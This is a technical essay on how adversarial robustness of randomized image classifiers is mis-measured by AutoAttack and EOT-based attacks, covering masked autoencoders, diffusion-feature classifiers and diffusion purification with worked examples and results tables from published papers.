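Suppose a model misclassifies an unaltered image on 10% of random draws, and altering the image doesn't change that rate. APGD checks the prediction at each of its 100 iterations. The probability that the model is wrong on at least one check is 1 − 0.9^100, or 99.997%, so APGD almost certainly records a success. When the model classifies the recorded image again with a fresh draw, it is still wrong only 10% of the time. Square Attack would stop at the first misclassification, after ten queries on average, out of a possible 5,000.

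The check after each attack is a fresh draw, so it filters out most of these false successes. But the image has to pass every check. The rand version makes three, one before the attacks and one after each of its two attacks, and the image passes all three with probability 0.9³, or 73%. The standard version makes five, which lowers the probability to 59%. On a test set of such images, AutoAttack would print a robust accuracy of 73% or 59%, although the model is right 90% of the time and no attack had any effect.

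### Too low in the log, too high on a second test

An evaluator can use the accuracy AutoAttack prints, or measure it again by running the model on the saved images. With a random model, one of these figures can be too high and the other too low.

Suppose the model is right on 90% of draws for the original image, 60% for the image found by APGD with cross-entropy, and 20% for the image found by APGD with DLR. An attacker who kept the most effective image would leave the model with 20% accuracy. AutoAttack's rand version instead has four possible outcomes.

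| First check that fails | Probability | Saved version | Accuracy on the saved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attacks | 10% | Original | 90% |
| After cross-entropy APGD | 36% | Cross-entropy | 60% |
| After APGD with DLR | 43.2% | DLR | 20% |
| None | 10.8% | Original | 90% |

The image counts as robust only in the last row, so over many such images AutoAttack prints 10.8%. This score makes the model look weaker than it is, because the model had to be right three times in a row. Testing the saved images again gives 49%, the average of the last column weighted by the probabilities. That is much too high, because the code saved the damaging DLR version less than half the time.

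### Random transformations

In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) report both kinds of figure. Their defence applies a random series of transformations, such as blurring, cropping and colour changes, to 20 copies of an image and averages the predicted probabilities. They tuned the strength of the transformations to maximise robustness, then attacked the defence on 1,000 test images each from CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. To score an attack, they generated the altered images once and ran the defence on them ten times with new random seeds. The table gives the mean accuracy over those ten runs, with 95% intervals.

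| Attack | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 | Imagenette, radius 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12 ± 0.54% | 89.04 ± 0.34% |
| PGD with EOT | 33.83 ± 0.44% | 70.79 ± 0.53% |
| AutoAttack, standard version with EOT | 61.13 ± 0.85% | 85.46 ± 0.43% |
| AutoAttack, rand version | – | 88.62 ± 0.46% |
| Their own attack | 29.91 ± 0.35% | 6.34 ± 0.35% |

AutoAttack did much worse than ordinary PGD with EOT on both datasets. The rand version, which is meant for models with random outputs, did worse than the standard version, even though it averaged 20 draws per gradient instead of 10. Its saved images lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, within the uncertainty of the measurement.

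AutoAttack's own count on Imagenette ended about 8 points below the figure from re-testing. It fell to 82.03% after cross-entropy APGD, 78.81% after targeted APGD, 78.03% after FAB and 77.34% after Square Attack. For the rand version, the count was 85.62% after the first attack and 83.83% after the second. The rand version's saved images were hardly more damaging than the originals, so most of that apparent drop probably came from checking the same images repeatedly.

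Sitawarin and colleagues name early stopping as one reason for AutoAttack's poor result. The standard version's own count of 77.34% is biased low, but it is still higher than the 70.79% under PGD with EOT, so the search itself must also have been weak.

Running too few iterations was probably part of the problem. With 10 draws per gradient, PGD with EOT left 82.34% accuracy after 50 iterations, 73.36% after 200 and 71.70% after 800. AutoAttack's gradient attacks stop after 100 iterations. Sitawarin and colleagues' attack needed more than a thousand before its results began to level off.

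The choice of loss also affected how well the attack worked. EOT usually averages the losses from separate draws, while this defence averages its outputs before choosing a class. The attack worked better when it averaged the logits first and applied the Carlini-Wagner loss to the result, which also changed the effect of additional draws.

| Accuracy on Imagenette after 200 steps | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
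|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the cross-entropy losses | 74.81% | 74.46% | 76.06% |
| Carlini-Wagner loss of the averaged logits | 70.67% | 66.59% | 62.48% |

Quadrupling the draws gained 8 points with the second loss and nothing with the first, so reporting "EOT with 20 draws" does not show that an attack was strong.

The remaining improvements were specific to the defence or to its network. The defence applies its transformations in a random order. Using the same order for all draws within an iteration made the gradient less noisy, though biased, and lowered accuracy under PGD with EOT from 70.79% to 51.44%. The final attack also put more weight on gradients that pass through the network's skip connections. It combined several momentum terms as well, and without momentum, accuracy stayed at 51%.

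These differences are large enough to reverse a comparison between defences. Sitawarin and colleagues measured 45.30% on CIFAR-10 for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. AutoAttack's score of 61.13% would put the random defence 16 points ahead of adversarial training, but the stronger attack puts it 15 points behind.

They also re-implemented BaRT, the defence that Gao and colleagues had tested with a few of its transformations. Some of BaRT's transformations have no usable gradient, so its developers had attacked it using small networks trained to imitate each transformation. On Imagenette, that attack left 52.32% accuracy. Using exact gradients wherever they existed lowered accuracy to 25.24%, and even ignoring the transformations when computing the gradient lowered it to 36.49%. Better scoring would not have revealed that the original attack was weak, because the fault was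 in its gradients.

### Testing each candidate 20 times

The selection error is easier to correct than a weak search. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied defences that add noise to an image and remove it with a diffusion model before classification. They found that the rand version gave higher accuracy on these defences than a short PGD attack did. They traced the difference to the single evaluation and changed the code.

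In the modified code, the model classifies each candidate 20 times, and the share of correct answers replaces the yes-or-no result. A candidate replaces the saved version of an image only if its share is lower. An image goes on to the next attack unless the model got it wrong all 20 times, and robust accuracy is the average of each image's lowest share. In the earlier example, the candidates would score about 90%, 60% and 20%. The code would almost always save the last one and report about 20%.

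The table shows the effect on three purifiers for CIFAR-10. DiffPure is an existing defence, and the other two use the same procedure with different diffusion models, DDPM and DDIM. The PGD attack used 20 steps and 10 draws per gradient.

| Purifier and norm | Rand version | Corrected rand version | PGD, same comparison | PGD, main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, l-infinity | 62.11% | 56.25% | 55.96% | 55.96% |
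| DDPM, l-infinity | 57.81% | 46.88% | 48.63% | 47.27% |
| DDIM, l-infinity | 50.20% | 40.62% | 44.73% | 42.19% |
| DiffPure, l2 | 81.84% | 76.37% | 75.78% | 75.78% |
| DDPM, l2 | 71.68% | 71.09% | 72.27% | 69.34% |
| DDIM, l2 | 77.15% | 70.70% | 71.68% | 70.02% |

The correction lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points under l-infinity and by 0.6 to 6.5 points under l2. The paper gives two sets of PGD figures for DDPM and DDIM. Those in the direct comparison are identical to the AutoAttack figures it reports for retrained versions of the same purifiers, so they were probably copied by mistake. In all six cases, the corrected rand version is within 2 points of the PGD figures in the main results.

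The uncorrected figures probably come from testing the saved images again, because they are higher than the corrected figures, as in the example where re-testing gave 49% instead of 20%. With the same candidates, AutoAttack's own count should be lower than the corrected figure on average, because it requires the model to be right at every check.

PGD computed only 200 gradients per image, while the rand version computed up to 4,000. The rand version had therefore been finding damaging images but not keeping them. The agreement after the correction doesn't show that the corrected figures are accurate, because longer PGD runs in the same paper lowered the l-infinity results by another 6 to 7 points. The corrected version also took nearly 25 hours on the DDPM purifier, five times as long as PGD, so Liu and colleagues used PGD for their other experiments.

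The corrected score still tends to be too low, though by less, because each share comes from only 20 draws and the lowest of several shares is often the one with unlucky draws. If the model is right 90% of the time on the original and on both altered versions, the lowest of the three shares averages about 84%, compared with 73% under the original code. The listed changes are confined to the file that runs the attacks in sequence, so APGD apparently still returns a point because the model got it wrong on one draw.

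Liu and colleagues published the change as a patch to AutoAttack. The patch cites the 2025 conference version of their paper, but in September 2025 the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms listed the official repository's last update as May 2024, so the official code apparently did not include the correction.

### When neither gradients nor queries help

Better scoring cannot help if the attacks never find damaging images. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) built random models on which both of AutoAttack's approaches fail.

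They placed a small denoising network in front of an existing classifier and trained only the denoiser, on adversarial examples, for at most one epoch and with a very low learning rate. The denoiser barely changes the image, and every part of it is differentiable, but the combined model masks its gradients. To make the model random, they trained three of these combined models and picked one at random for each prediction and each gradient computation.

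The table shows results on 500 CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 8/255. The underlying classifiers had some adversarial training at a radius of 2/255. The gradient attacks were those in AutoAttack's standard version for the single model and APGD with EOT for the ensemble. The last column shows how the full models did on images made by running APGD on the classifiers without the denoisers.

| Model | No attack | After the gradient attacks | After adding Square Attack | Images transferred from the undefended classifiers |
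|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0 ± 4.3% | 15.2 ± 3.2% |
| Random ensemble of three | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8 ± 2.5% | 18.2 ± 3.6% |

Square Attack lowered the single model's accuracy by 51 points, which exposed the masked gradients. It lowered the ensemble's accuracy by less than 2 points, although the transferred images show that the ensemble's true robust accuracy was no higher than about 18%. Even someone who added Square Attack to the rand version would have reported a robust accuracy of 90.8% for the ensemble.

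Randomness alone can weaken Square Attack. Boytsov and colleagues also tested ensembles of three ordinary ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with no denoisers and no adversarial training. PGD reduced accuracy to 2%, but Square Attack reduced it only to 76%, compared with 1% on a single network. A square may seem to help only because a different network produced the output, and once a lucky choice of network has given the attack a very good score, later changes that do help may fail to beat it.

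Gradient masking blocks the gradient attacks and randomness blocks Square Attack, so a model that has both can defeat the whole ensemble. The rand version's lack of a black-box attack is therefore a serious gap, but adding the standard Square Attack doesn't solve the problem. Croce and Hein's 2020 protocol, which averaged the score over 20 passes before accepting a square, is more promising, but it takes far more computation and they did not test it on this kind of model.

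An evaluator can also check for masking by fixing the random draw, for example by always using the same member of the ensemble, and running the standard version on the resulting deterministic model. The single-model row suggests that this would have exposed the problem. This check is only a diagnostic, because a real attacker would not know the draw.

AutoAttack does work on some random ensembles. Boytsov and colleagues built three ensembles, each combining a ResNet, a WideResNet and a vision transformer. They used adversarial training and no denoisers. PGD without averaging left 64% to 67% accuracy. AutoAttack with EOT left 29%, 42% and 47%, slightly below the average accuracy of the individual networks under PGD. The networks had informative gradients, and averaging let the attack find changes that fooled all three networks in an ensemble.

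### What to report

An evaluator should report some details with the robustness score of a random model that a deterministic model doesn't require. One is how many draws the model uses for each prediction. The defence of Sitawarin and colleagues uses 20, so its answers vary less than those of a model that uses one. The evaluator should also report how many draws the attack used per gradient and whether it averaged losses, probabilities or logits, since the effect of additional draws depended on that choice.

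Selection and scoring need separate random draws. To choose between versions of an image, the evaluator can run the model on each version 20 times or more and keep the version with the lowest accuracy. The final score should come from new draws on the chosen versions. In the example where the attack had no effect, this would give 90% on average, instead of the 84% from the selection step. The random seed must also change between the two steps so that scoring doesn't repeat the draws used for selection.

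Scoring needs fewer draws per image than selection does. With 20 draws, the accuracy on one image can have a standard error of 11 percentage points, which is large enough to lead to the wrong version being selected. Over 1,000 images with 10 draws each, the errors on individual images largely cancel and contribute at most 0.5 points to the standard error of the average.

Evaluators should state which source of variation an interval covers. The interval of ±0.35 points around the 6.34% on Imagenette covers only new random draws on the same altered images. The choice of 1,000 test images adds about ±1.5 points at 95% confidence, and running the attack again would add more. The stated confidence level can also be wrong. Boytsov and colleagues describe the intervals in the ensemble table as 99% intervals, but their widths are close to those of 95% intervals for 500 images.

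Running the evaluation with the radius set to zero shows how much of a result comes from the way errors are counted. No attack can change an image at that radius, so any drop below ordinary accuracy is an error in the procedure. The test is also useful for models that should be deterministic. Boytsov and colleagues point out that a PyTorch model left in training mode by mistake can keep dropping activations at random and behave like a random ensemble.

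## Encoders that mask or add noise, masked autoencoders and diffusion features

An encoder is a network that turns an image into features, a list of numbers that a smaller network, the head, uses to classify the image. Two popular kinds are masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in missing parts of images, and diffusion models, which learn by removing noise. If the encoder still masks random parts of the image or adds fresh noise at inference, the classifier built on it is a random model. Otherwise the classifier is deterministic, even if its training involved randomness.

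### When a masked autoencoder is random

A masked autoencoder (MAE) divides an image into square patches, hides a random selection of them and learns to reconstruct the hidden patches from the visible ones. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. If the mask hides 75% of them, or 147, the encoder processes only the remaining 49, and a decoder predicts the pixel values of the hidden ones.

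This training takes little compute because it discards most of the image. *MIMIR* (2023) applies masked pretraining to adversarial examples, with the same 75% of the image masked.

After pretraining, developers usually drop the decoder, attach a classification head and fine-tune the network on complete images. Every patch is then visible, so the same image always gives the same logits and AutoAttack's standard version applies.

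If masking stays on at inference, each run uses a different set of 49 patches, out of more than 10^46 possible sets, so the model can give different outputs for the same image. AutoAttack's automatic check should detect this and recommend the rand version.

### What a mask hides from the attacker

A hidden patch does not affect the output, so the gradient is exactly zero for all its pixels. One draw of the mask therefore gives the attacker no gradient for 147 of the 196 patches.

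Averaging the gradient over several random masks (EOT) covers patches that a single mask hides. After 20 independent draws, the probability that a given patch has been hidden every time is 0.75^20, or 0.3%. The attacker can cover every patch faster by splitting the 196 patches at random into four groups of 49 and showing the model one group at a time, so that each patch is visible exactly once.

| Draws | Patches without a gradient, independent masks (average) | Patches without a gradient, complementary masks |
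|---|---|---|
| 1 | 147 | 147 |
| 4 | 62 | 0 |
| 8 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0 |

Complementary masks do not bias the estimate, because each of the four is an ordinary random mask on its own. They also cover the patches evenly, since five sets of four show every patch five times, while 20 independent masks show about 9% of the patches at most twice. The rand version uses whatever masks the encoder randomly draws, so an evaluator would have to add complementary masks to the code.

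Masking also makes the gradient estimate noisier, because a patch that appears in five of 20 draws has a gradient averaged over only those five. In the earlier example of a gradient component with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, averaging over 20 draws gave the right sign 67% of the time. If masking hides that component in three quarters of the draws, the figure falls to 59%, and it takes 80 draws to get back to 67%. Those 80 masked passes take about as much computation as 20 complete ones, because the encoder processes only a quarter of the patches in each.

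An attack on a single mask carries over poorly to the next. Two independent masks share about 12 visible patches on average (49 × 49/196). If the attacker alters only the patches visible under one mask, about a quarter of them will be visible in the next run. All four attacks in the standard version have this weakness. FAB, for example, would look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification under the current mask and put all of it into the 49 visible patches.

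Near the end of Square Attack's run on a 224 by 224 image, its squares are 18 pixels wide and usually touch four patches. About 31% of the time, the mask hides all four, and the square has no effect on the output. The score still changes because the mask has changed, so the attack may keep a useless square or reject a useful one.

The norm also affects how much masking limits the attacker. Under l-infinity, the attacker can alter all 196 patches at full strength, so every visible patch has the maximum change whichever mask the model draws. Under l2, if the attacker spreads the change evenly, the part in the visible quarter has a length of only ε/2.

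These calculations assume that the mask is independent of the image. Some models choose patches by their content, for example by keeping those that receive the most attention. In these models, altering the image can change the mask, which ordinary EOT does not account for.

### Robustness without masking at inference

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting*, compared MAE pretraining with four other ways of training the same vision transformer. They fine-tuned the pretrained networks on ImageNet without adversarial training, then attacked them with 20-step PGD and AutoAttack, both under the l-infinity norm. They do not say which version of AutoAttack they used, but the standard version suits these networks because they are deterministic.

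| Training | Unaltered images | PGD, 0.5/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5/255 | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.8% | 26.2% | 6.1% | 8.8% | 0.1% |
| MoCo v3 | 83.1% | 32.1% | 7.8% | 11.9% | 0.4% |
| BEiT | 83.2% | 25.0% | 4.5% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| PeCo | 84.5% | 31.2% | 3.9% | 13.1% | 0.1% |
| MAE | 83.6% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The MAE did worst in every attack column. But these radii are very small. The usual radius for ImageNet is 4/255, and even at 1/255 all five networks have almost no robustness under AutoAttack. The ranking also depends on the attack. PeCo beats supervised training by 5 points under PGD but is 2 points worse under AutoAttack.

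BEiT and PeCo also learn by filling in masked patches, so masking alone cannot explain the MAE's weakness. An MAE predicts raw pixels, while BEiT and PeCo predict a code that summarises each patch. Huang, Dong and colleagues think predicting pixels makes the network depend on an image's medium and high frequencies, which carry fine texture and are also where attacks make most of their changes. When they filtered those frequencies out of unaltered images, the MAE lost more accuracy than the other networks. This fits their explanation, although it is a correlation across five networks.

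Their remedy adds a learned pattern to the medium and high frequencies of each image before classification. They group the training images into 1,000 clusters, learn one pattern per cluster and give each test image the pattern of the nearest cluster. They then add the logits for the image with and without the pattern to get the final answer, and no step is random.

| Defence on the MAE, radius 1/255 | Unaltered images | PGD | Carlini-Wagner attack | AutoAttack |
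|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 1.9% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial examples in pretraining only | 83.7% | 8.4% | 7.2% | 0.0% |
| Frequency patterns | 82.7% | 69.3% | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Frequency patterns, differentiable choice | 82.7% | 53.8% | 68.6% | 14.0% |

The choice of the nearest cluster has no useful gradient, so the attack treats the pattern as fixed. Huang, Dong and colleagues therefore also tested a version with a differentiable choice, and argue from the results that obfuscated gradients don't explain the robustness. This argument is weak, because making the choice differentiable lowered accuracy under PGD by 15 points, and AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 14–16% in both versions. Most of the 69.3% accuracy was due to the weakness of 20-step PGD. The remaining improvement is from zero to about 15% at a radius of 1/255.

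### Masking as a defence

Masking at inference seems a natural defence, because hiding a patch also hides whatever the attacker did to it. In *Adversarial Purification of Information Masking*, Liu, Lian and colleagues (2023) present IMPure, a purifier that reconstructs every patch from other patches and assembles the results into a new image for an ordinary classifier. They reason that any perturbation left in a reconstructed patch comes mainly from the original patch at that position or from patches with similar content. Masking deals with the first source, and to deal with the second they mix purified and attacked images during training, so that the purifier learns to compensate for what remains.

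They report state-of-the-art results against nine attacks with three ImageNet classifiers. These results are weak evidence of robustness to an attacker with full knowledge unless the attacks computed their gradients through both the purifier and the classifier. Every reconstructed pixel still depends on pixels the attacker controls, so an attack could use the visible patches to spoil the reconstruction of the hidden ones. IMPure is deterministic if its masks are fixed and random if it draws new ones on each run.

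Some evidence suggests that attacks do spread through the reconstruction. In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) used AutoAttack to make an imperceptible change to an image, and found that an MAE reconstructed the altered image much worse than the original. An MAE fills in a hidden patch by giving more weight, or attention, to some visible patches than to others. This MAE relied on similar patches in the original image but gave high weight to distant, dissimilar ones in the altered image. The paper also proves a lower bound on the reconstruction error that rises with the squared change in these attention weights.

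Their defence, AMRM-Pure, uses this sensitivity by optimising the incoming image to try to undo the disturbance in the attention weights, then classifying the result. RobustBench excludes models that, like this one, run an optimisation loop at inference, and AutoAttack's code prints a warning for them. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) instead trains a purifier, MAEP, in advance, with one loss for removing the attack and another, based on masked patches, for preserving the image's content.

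Luo, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *RANDOM MASK*, use a permanent mask. They remove randomly chosen neurons from the early layers of a convolutional network before training and never change the selection, so the finished network is deterministic. They tested it mainly on adversarial examples made for other networks. On transferred PGD examples, its accuracy was 90.30%, compared with 86.00% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues and 7.56% for an ordinary network.

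AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues to 44.04%, so the middle figure, measured with transferred examples, overstates that network's robust accuracy by at least 40 percentage points. The overstatement may be even larger for the masked network, because it differs more from the networks for which Luo and colleagues made the examples.

No one appears to have published a result from AutoAttack's rand version, its test for models with random outputs, on a masked autoencoder that draws a new mask at inference. The test would be weaker on such a model than on most random models, because each patch would receive a gradient in only about five of the 20 draws.

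### Classifying with diffusion features

A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise from images. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many steps. The network's internal feature maps also help to recognise what is in a picture. In *Do text-free diffusion models learn discriminative visual representations?*, Mukhopadhyay, Gwilliam and colleagues found such feature maps in a model trained without text or labels.

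A classifier can use these features without generating anything. It first adds noise to the image $x_0$, which takes it to step t of the diffusion process:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The noise ε is drawn anew on each run. Because $\bar\alpha_t$ falls as t rises, later steps contain more noise and less of the image. The noisy image then passes once through the frozen denoising network, a U-Net built from a sequence of blocks. The classifier takes the feature maps from block b, averages them over areas of the image and passes the result to a small head, which is the only part that needs training.

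With the standard noise schedule for the model used below, the noise has a standard deviation of about 6 at step 10, 14 at step 30, 22 at step 50 and 39 at step 90. These values are on the 0-to-255 pixel scale and are adjusted for the slight dimming of the image. An attacker with the usual CIFAR-10 radius can change each pixel value by at most 8.

The extractor is much easier to attack than a purifier that runs the denoising network many times. Its noising step and single U-Net pass are both differentiable, so an attacker can compute the gradient for one noise sample with one forward and one backward pass. The main complication is that each run adds new noise.

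### An ensemble that scores above its own component

Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, built classifiers of this kind and argued that diffusion features provide robustness with little computation, because they require no adversarial training. They acknowledged that the best adversarially trained networks do better. On CIFAR-10 they tried a single linear layer and a single self-attention layer as the head, with different blocks and steps.

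| Head | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini-Wagner attack | FAB | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, b = 8, t = 30 | 77% | 49.19% | 37.02% | 74.08% | 40.93% | 5% |
| Linear, b = 8, t = 10 | 81% | 60.64% | 23.92% | 77.03% | 59.55% | 4% |
| Linear, b = 7, t = 10 | 82% | 5.59% | 51.00% | 76.81% | 6.92% | 5% |
| Attention, b = 8, t = 50 | 81% | 34.05% | 77.41% | 78.75% | 33.40% | 46% |
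| Attention, b = 8, t = 90 | 73% | 39.43% | 72.38% | 72.77% | 44.38% | 56% |
| Attention, b = 7, t = 90 | 71% | 34.81% | 69.80% | 69.84% | 41.09% | 53% |

The linear heads score 4% to 5% under AutoAttack, against as much as 59.55% under APGD alone. The loss function may explain part of this drop, since the Carlini-Wagner attack left the second linear head at 24% and APGD left it at 60%. The drop undermines one of the paper's main comparisons, in which Yagoda and colleagues used 20-step PGD to compare their classifiers with earlier pretrained ones. The first linear head had the best result in that comparison, 49%, but it scores 5% under AutoAttack.

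The attention heads have the opposite problem, scoring 12 to 13 points higher under AutoAttack than under APGD, one of its components. With worst-case scoring and the same images and settings, a deterministic model cannot score higher under AutoAttack than under APGD. For a random model, the count that AutoAttack prints should also be lower on average, because of the repeated checks. A higher figure means that the two columns measure different things or that something went wrong in the evaluation.

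Yagoda and colleagues don't state which version of AutoAttack they used or how many images they tested, so the reason has to be inferred. One possible reason is a small sample. All six AutoAttack scores for the diffusion classifiers are whole numbers, which could result from testing 100 images or from rounding. With 100 images, a score of 46% has a standard error of 5 points, so chance could explain part of a 12-point gap.

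The two tests may also have had different settings. If the standalone APGD ran longer or with a larger radius than the APGD inside the ensemble, it could easily have found more adversarial examples.

A third possibility is the scoring fault that Liu and colleagues corrected on diffusion purifiers, in which AutoAttack finds damaging images but fails to save them. To estimate its size here, suppose the evaluator ran the rand version and then tested the saved images again. Suppose too that both attacks are as strong as APGD alone, and that every image is alike, so the first attention head is right on 81% of draws for any unaltered image and 33.4% for any altered one. The earlier calculation for a single image then gives these results.

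| Attention head | AutoAttack, reported | Re-tested images, calculated |
|---|---|---|
| b = 8, t = 50 | 46% | 46.7% |
| b = 8, t = 90 | 56% | 56.2% |
| b = 7, t = 90 | 53% | 53.3% |

The agreement is very close, but some of it must be luck. A model gets many real images right or wrong nearly every time, which makes the scoring error smaller than it would be if all images were alike. For the first linear head, the same calculation gives 54%, while the reported figure is 5%. Scoring is a plausible cause of the attention heads' results, but only the code and saved images could confirm this.

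Some of the other attacks also look faulty. Ten-step PGD left all six classifiers within a point of their accuracy on unaltered images, while single-step FGSM reduced the accuracy of each by at least 8 points. An iterative attack that does worse than a single-step one usually has a poor step size or another wrong setting. The paper's ImageNet results, 46.3% for a linear head and 39.0% for an attention head, rely on ten-step PGD alone.

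Yagoda and colleagues recommend using AutoAttack to choose the step t because it combines several strong attacks. If the evaluation is faulty, this choice can favour noise that weakens the attack over noise that makes the classifier more robust. Moving from step 50 to step 90 in block 8 lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 8 points and raised the AutoAttack score by 10, but these figures do not show how much of the gain reflects greater robustness.

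### Averaging over the noise

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, February 2026) re-evaluated the attention head at b = 8 and t = 50. A simple attack with EOT reduced its robust accuracy from the reported 46.0% to 17.3%.

The original results already supported part of that correction. Accuracy was 33.40% under APGD and 31.18% under the basic iterative method, a form of PGD that starts at the original image. Reporting the lowest figure would have removed about 15 of the 29 points. Removing the other 14 required a better attack, one that averaged over the noise.

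Huang, Chen and Lin do not give the number of draws, steps or test images, so the precision of the 17.3% is unknown. With 100 images, the 95% interval would be about 7 points either way, still well short of 46%. The 17.3% comes from one simple attack, and more draws or a different loss might lower it further. The result also applies to only one head at one step. The heads at step 90, which had the highest AutoAttack scores, use stronger noise and should need more draws to attack well.

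It is unclear from the re-evaluation which version of AutoAttack produced the original figure. If it was the standard version, which computes each gradient from a single draw, the lack of averaging explains much of the error. The rand version already averages over 20 draws, so if that was used, the fault is more likely to be in the scoring.

### Fixing the noise

Huang, Chen and Lin also trained a linear head on frozen features from another diffusion model, EDM, and kept the noise fixed during the attack instead of drawing new noise on each run. This made the classifier deterministic, so its robustness could not come from noise that the attack failed to average out.

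Huang, Chen and Lin compared diffusion features on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, at a range of perturbation radii. The diffusion features were more robust to small changes than the ordinary network, but much less robust than the adversarially trained one. They conclude that such features are partially robust and still need robust training to be competitive.

Fixing the noise answers a narrower question than attacking the random model does, because it gives the attacker the noise vector in advance. With perfect attacks, the two quantities would satisfy

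$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\Big[\min_{z}\mathbf{1}\big[f(z,\epsilon)\text{ is right}\big]\Big] \;\le\; \min_{z}\ \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[f(z,\epsilon)\text{ is right}\big]\Big].$$

Here z ranges over the images in the threat model. On the left, the attacker picks a new z for each noise vector ε, and on the right, the attacker must use the same z for all of them. Suppose there are only three equally likely noise vectors, and a different altered image fools the model for each one. With the noise fixed, the attacker always succeeds and robust accuracy is 0%. With fresh noise, any one of the three images fools the model only a third of the time, so robust accuracy is 67%.

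Low accuracy under attack with fixed noise shows that the features themselves do not resist the attack, and that any remaining protection has to come from the attacker not knowing the noise. It doesn't prove that the random model is weak. High accuracy would be more useful because, if the attack was strong, it would suggest that the features are robust without randomness.

The fixed-noise test used a different diffusion model and a linear head, so it is not a second measurement of Yagoda and colleagues' 46%. The EOT attack shows that one particular random classifier was much less robust than reported, and the fixed-noise test suggests that the features of a similar model cannot provide the missing robustness by themselves.

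For this test, each image must keep the same noise throughout the attack. Noise is often fixed by resetting the random seed before each pass, but this ties each noise vector to a position in the batch. AutoAttack drops images as it breaks them, so the remaining images move to new positions and receive different noise. The model would pass the automatic check for random outputs, which runs the same batch several times, but would behave like a random model during the attack. Using one noise vector for all images or storing a vector with each image avoids this. Repeating the evaluation with several vectors would show how much the result depends on the choice of vector. The same precautions apply to a masked autoencoder with a fixed mask, where the attacker can ignore the 147 hidden patches and concentrate on the other 49.

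Huang, Chen and Lin found the features more useful in training. They add a loss to adversarial training that rewards similarity between the classifier's features and those of the frozen diffusion model, then discard the diffusion model after training. The finished classifier is an ordinary deterministic network, so the standard version of AutoAttack applies.

On a WideResNet-28-10 trained for CIFAR-10 with a million synthetic images, this raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 63.35% to 64.09% at a radius of 8/255, and accuracy on unaltered images from 91.12% to 92.32%. Under l2 at a radius of 0.5, robust accuracy rose from 66.70% to 69.19%. Training took about 4% longer. The network under attack has the same structure with and without the method, so the gain of 0.7 points is less doubtful than it would be for a defence that adds a component at inference.

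The benefit seems to depend on how the encoder was trained. When Huang, Chen and Lin used features from a masked autoencoder as the target on ImageNet, training collapsed within a few epochs, even after they reduced the weight of the added loss to a twelfth of its usual value. Features from DINOv3 and CLIP led to the same collapse. Training an encoder on noisy images was not enough to produce the benefit. When they trained the encoder part of the diffusion network to classify the same noisy images directly, it became about as accurate as a linear head on the diffusion features, but using its features as the target made the final classifier less robust.

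## Diffusion purification, where the attack passes through many random steps

A diffusion purifier runs the denoising network many times, removing a little noise each time, and gives the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier, whereas a diffusion feature extractor runs the network only once. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known purifier, DiffPure, and reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255. Later evaluations measured this accuracy at between 42% and 56%, and researchers disagree about how much of the remaining robustness is real.

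### How DiffPure works

DiffPure first adds Gaussian noise to the image, using the formula given earlier for diffusion features. On CIFAR-10 it stops at step 100 of the 1,000 that lead to pure noise. With the standard noise schedule, the noise at that step has a standard deviation of about 43 on the 0-to-255 scale, more than five times the largest change the attacker can make to a pixel value.

The network then removes the noise in small steps. DiffPure solves a continuous version of this process. In the discrete version, called DDPM, each step is

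$$x_{t-1} = a_t\,x_t - b_t\,\hat n(x_t) + s_t\,z_t.$$

Here $\hat n(x_t)$ is the network's estimate of the noise in the current image, and $z_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The noise schedule sets $a_t$, which is slightly above 1, and $b_t$ and $s_t$, which are small. Each step therefore subtracts a little of the estimated noise and adds a little new noise. Over 100 steps, the model uses about 300,000 random numbers to classify one CIFAR-10 image.

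Nie and colleagues expected the noise to drown out the attacker's small changes while leaving the object recognisable. They proved that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of unaltered ones. The theorem is about whole distributions, so it doesn't guarantee that the classifier will label any particular attacked image correctly. More noise also removes more of the image. In their tests, accuracy on unaltered images fell steadily as they added noise, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell.

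### Differentiating a hundred steps

A white-box attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the original image. If $J_t$ is the matrix of derivatives of the step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$, and $\hat x_0$ is the purified image, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{100}}\; J_{100}^{\top} J_{99}^{\top}\cdots J_1^{\top}\,\nabla_{\hat x_0} L.$$

Software normally computes this product by storing the network's internal values from every step, so memory use grows with the number of steps.

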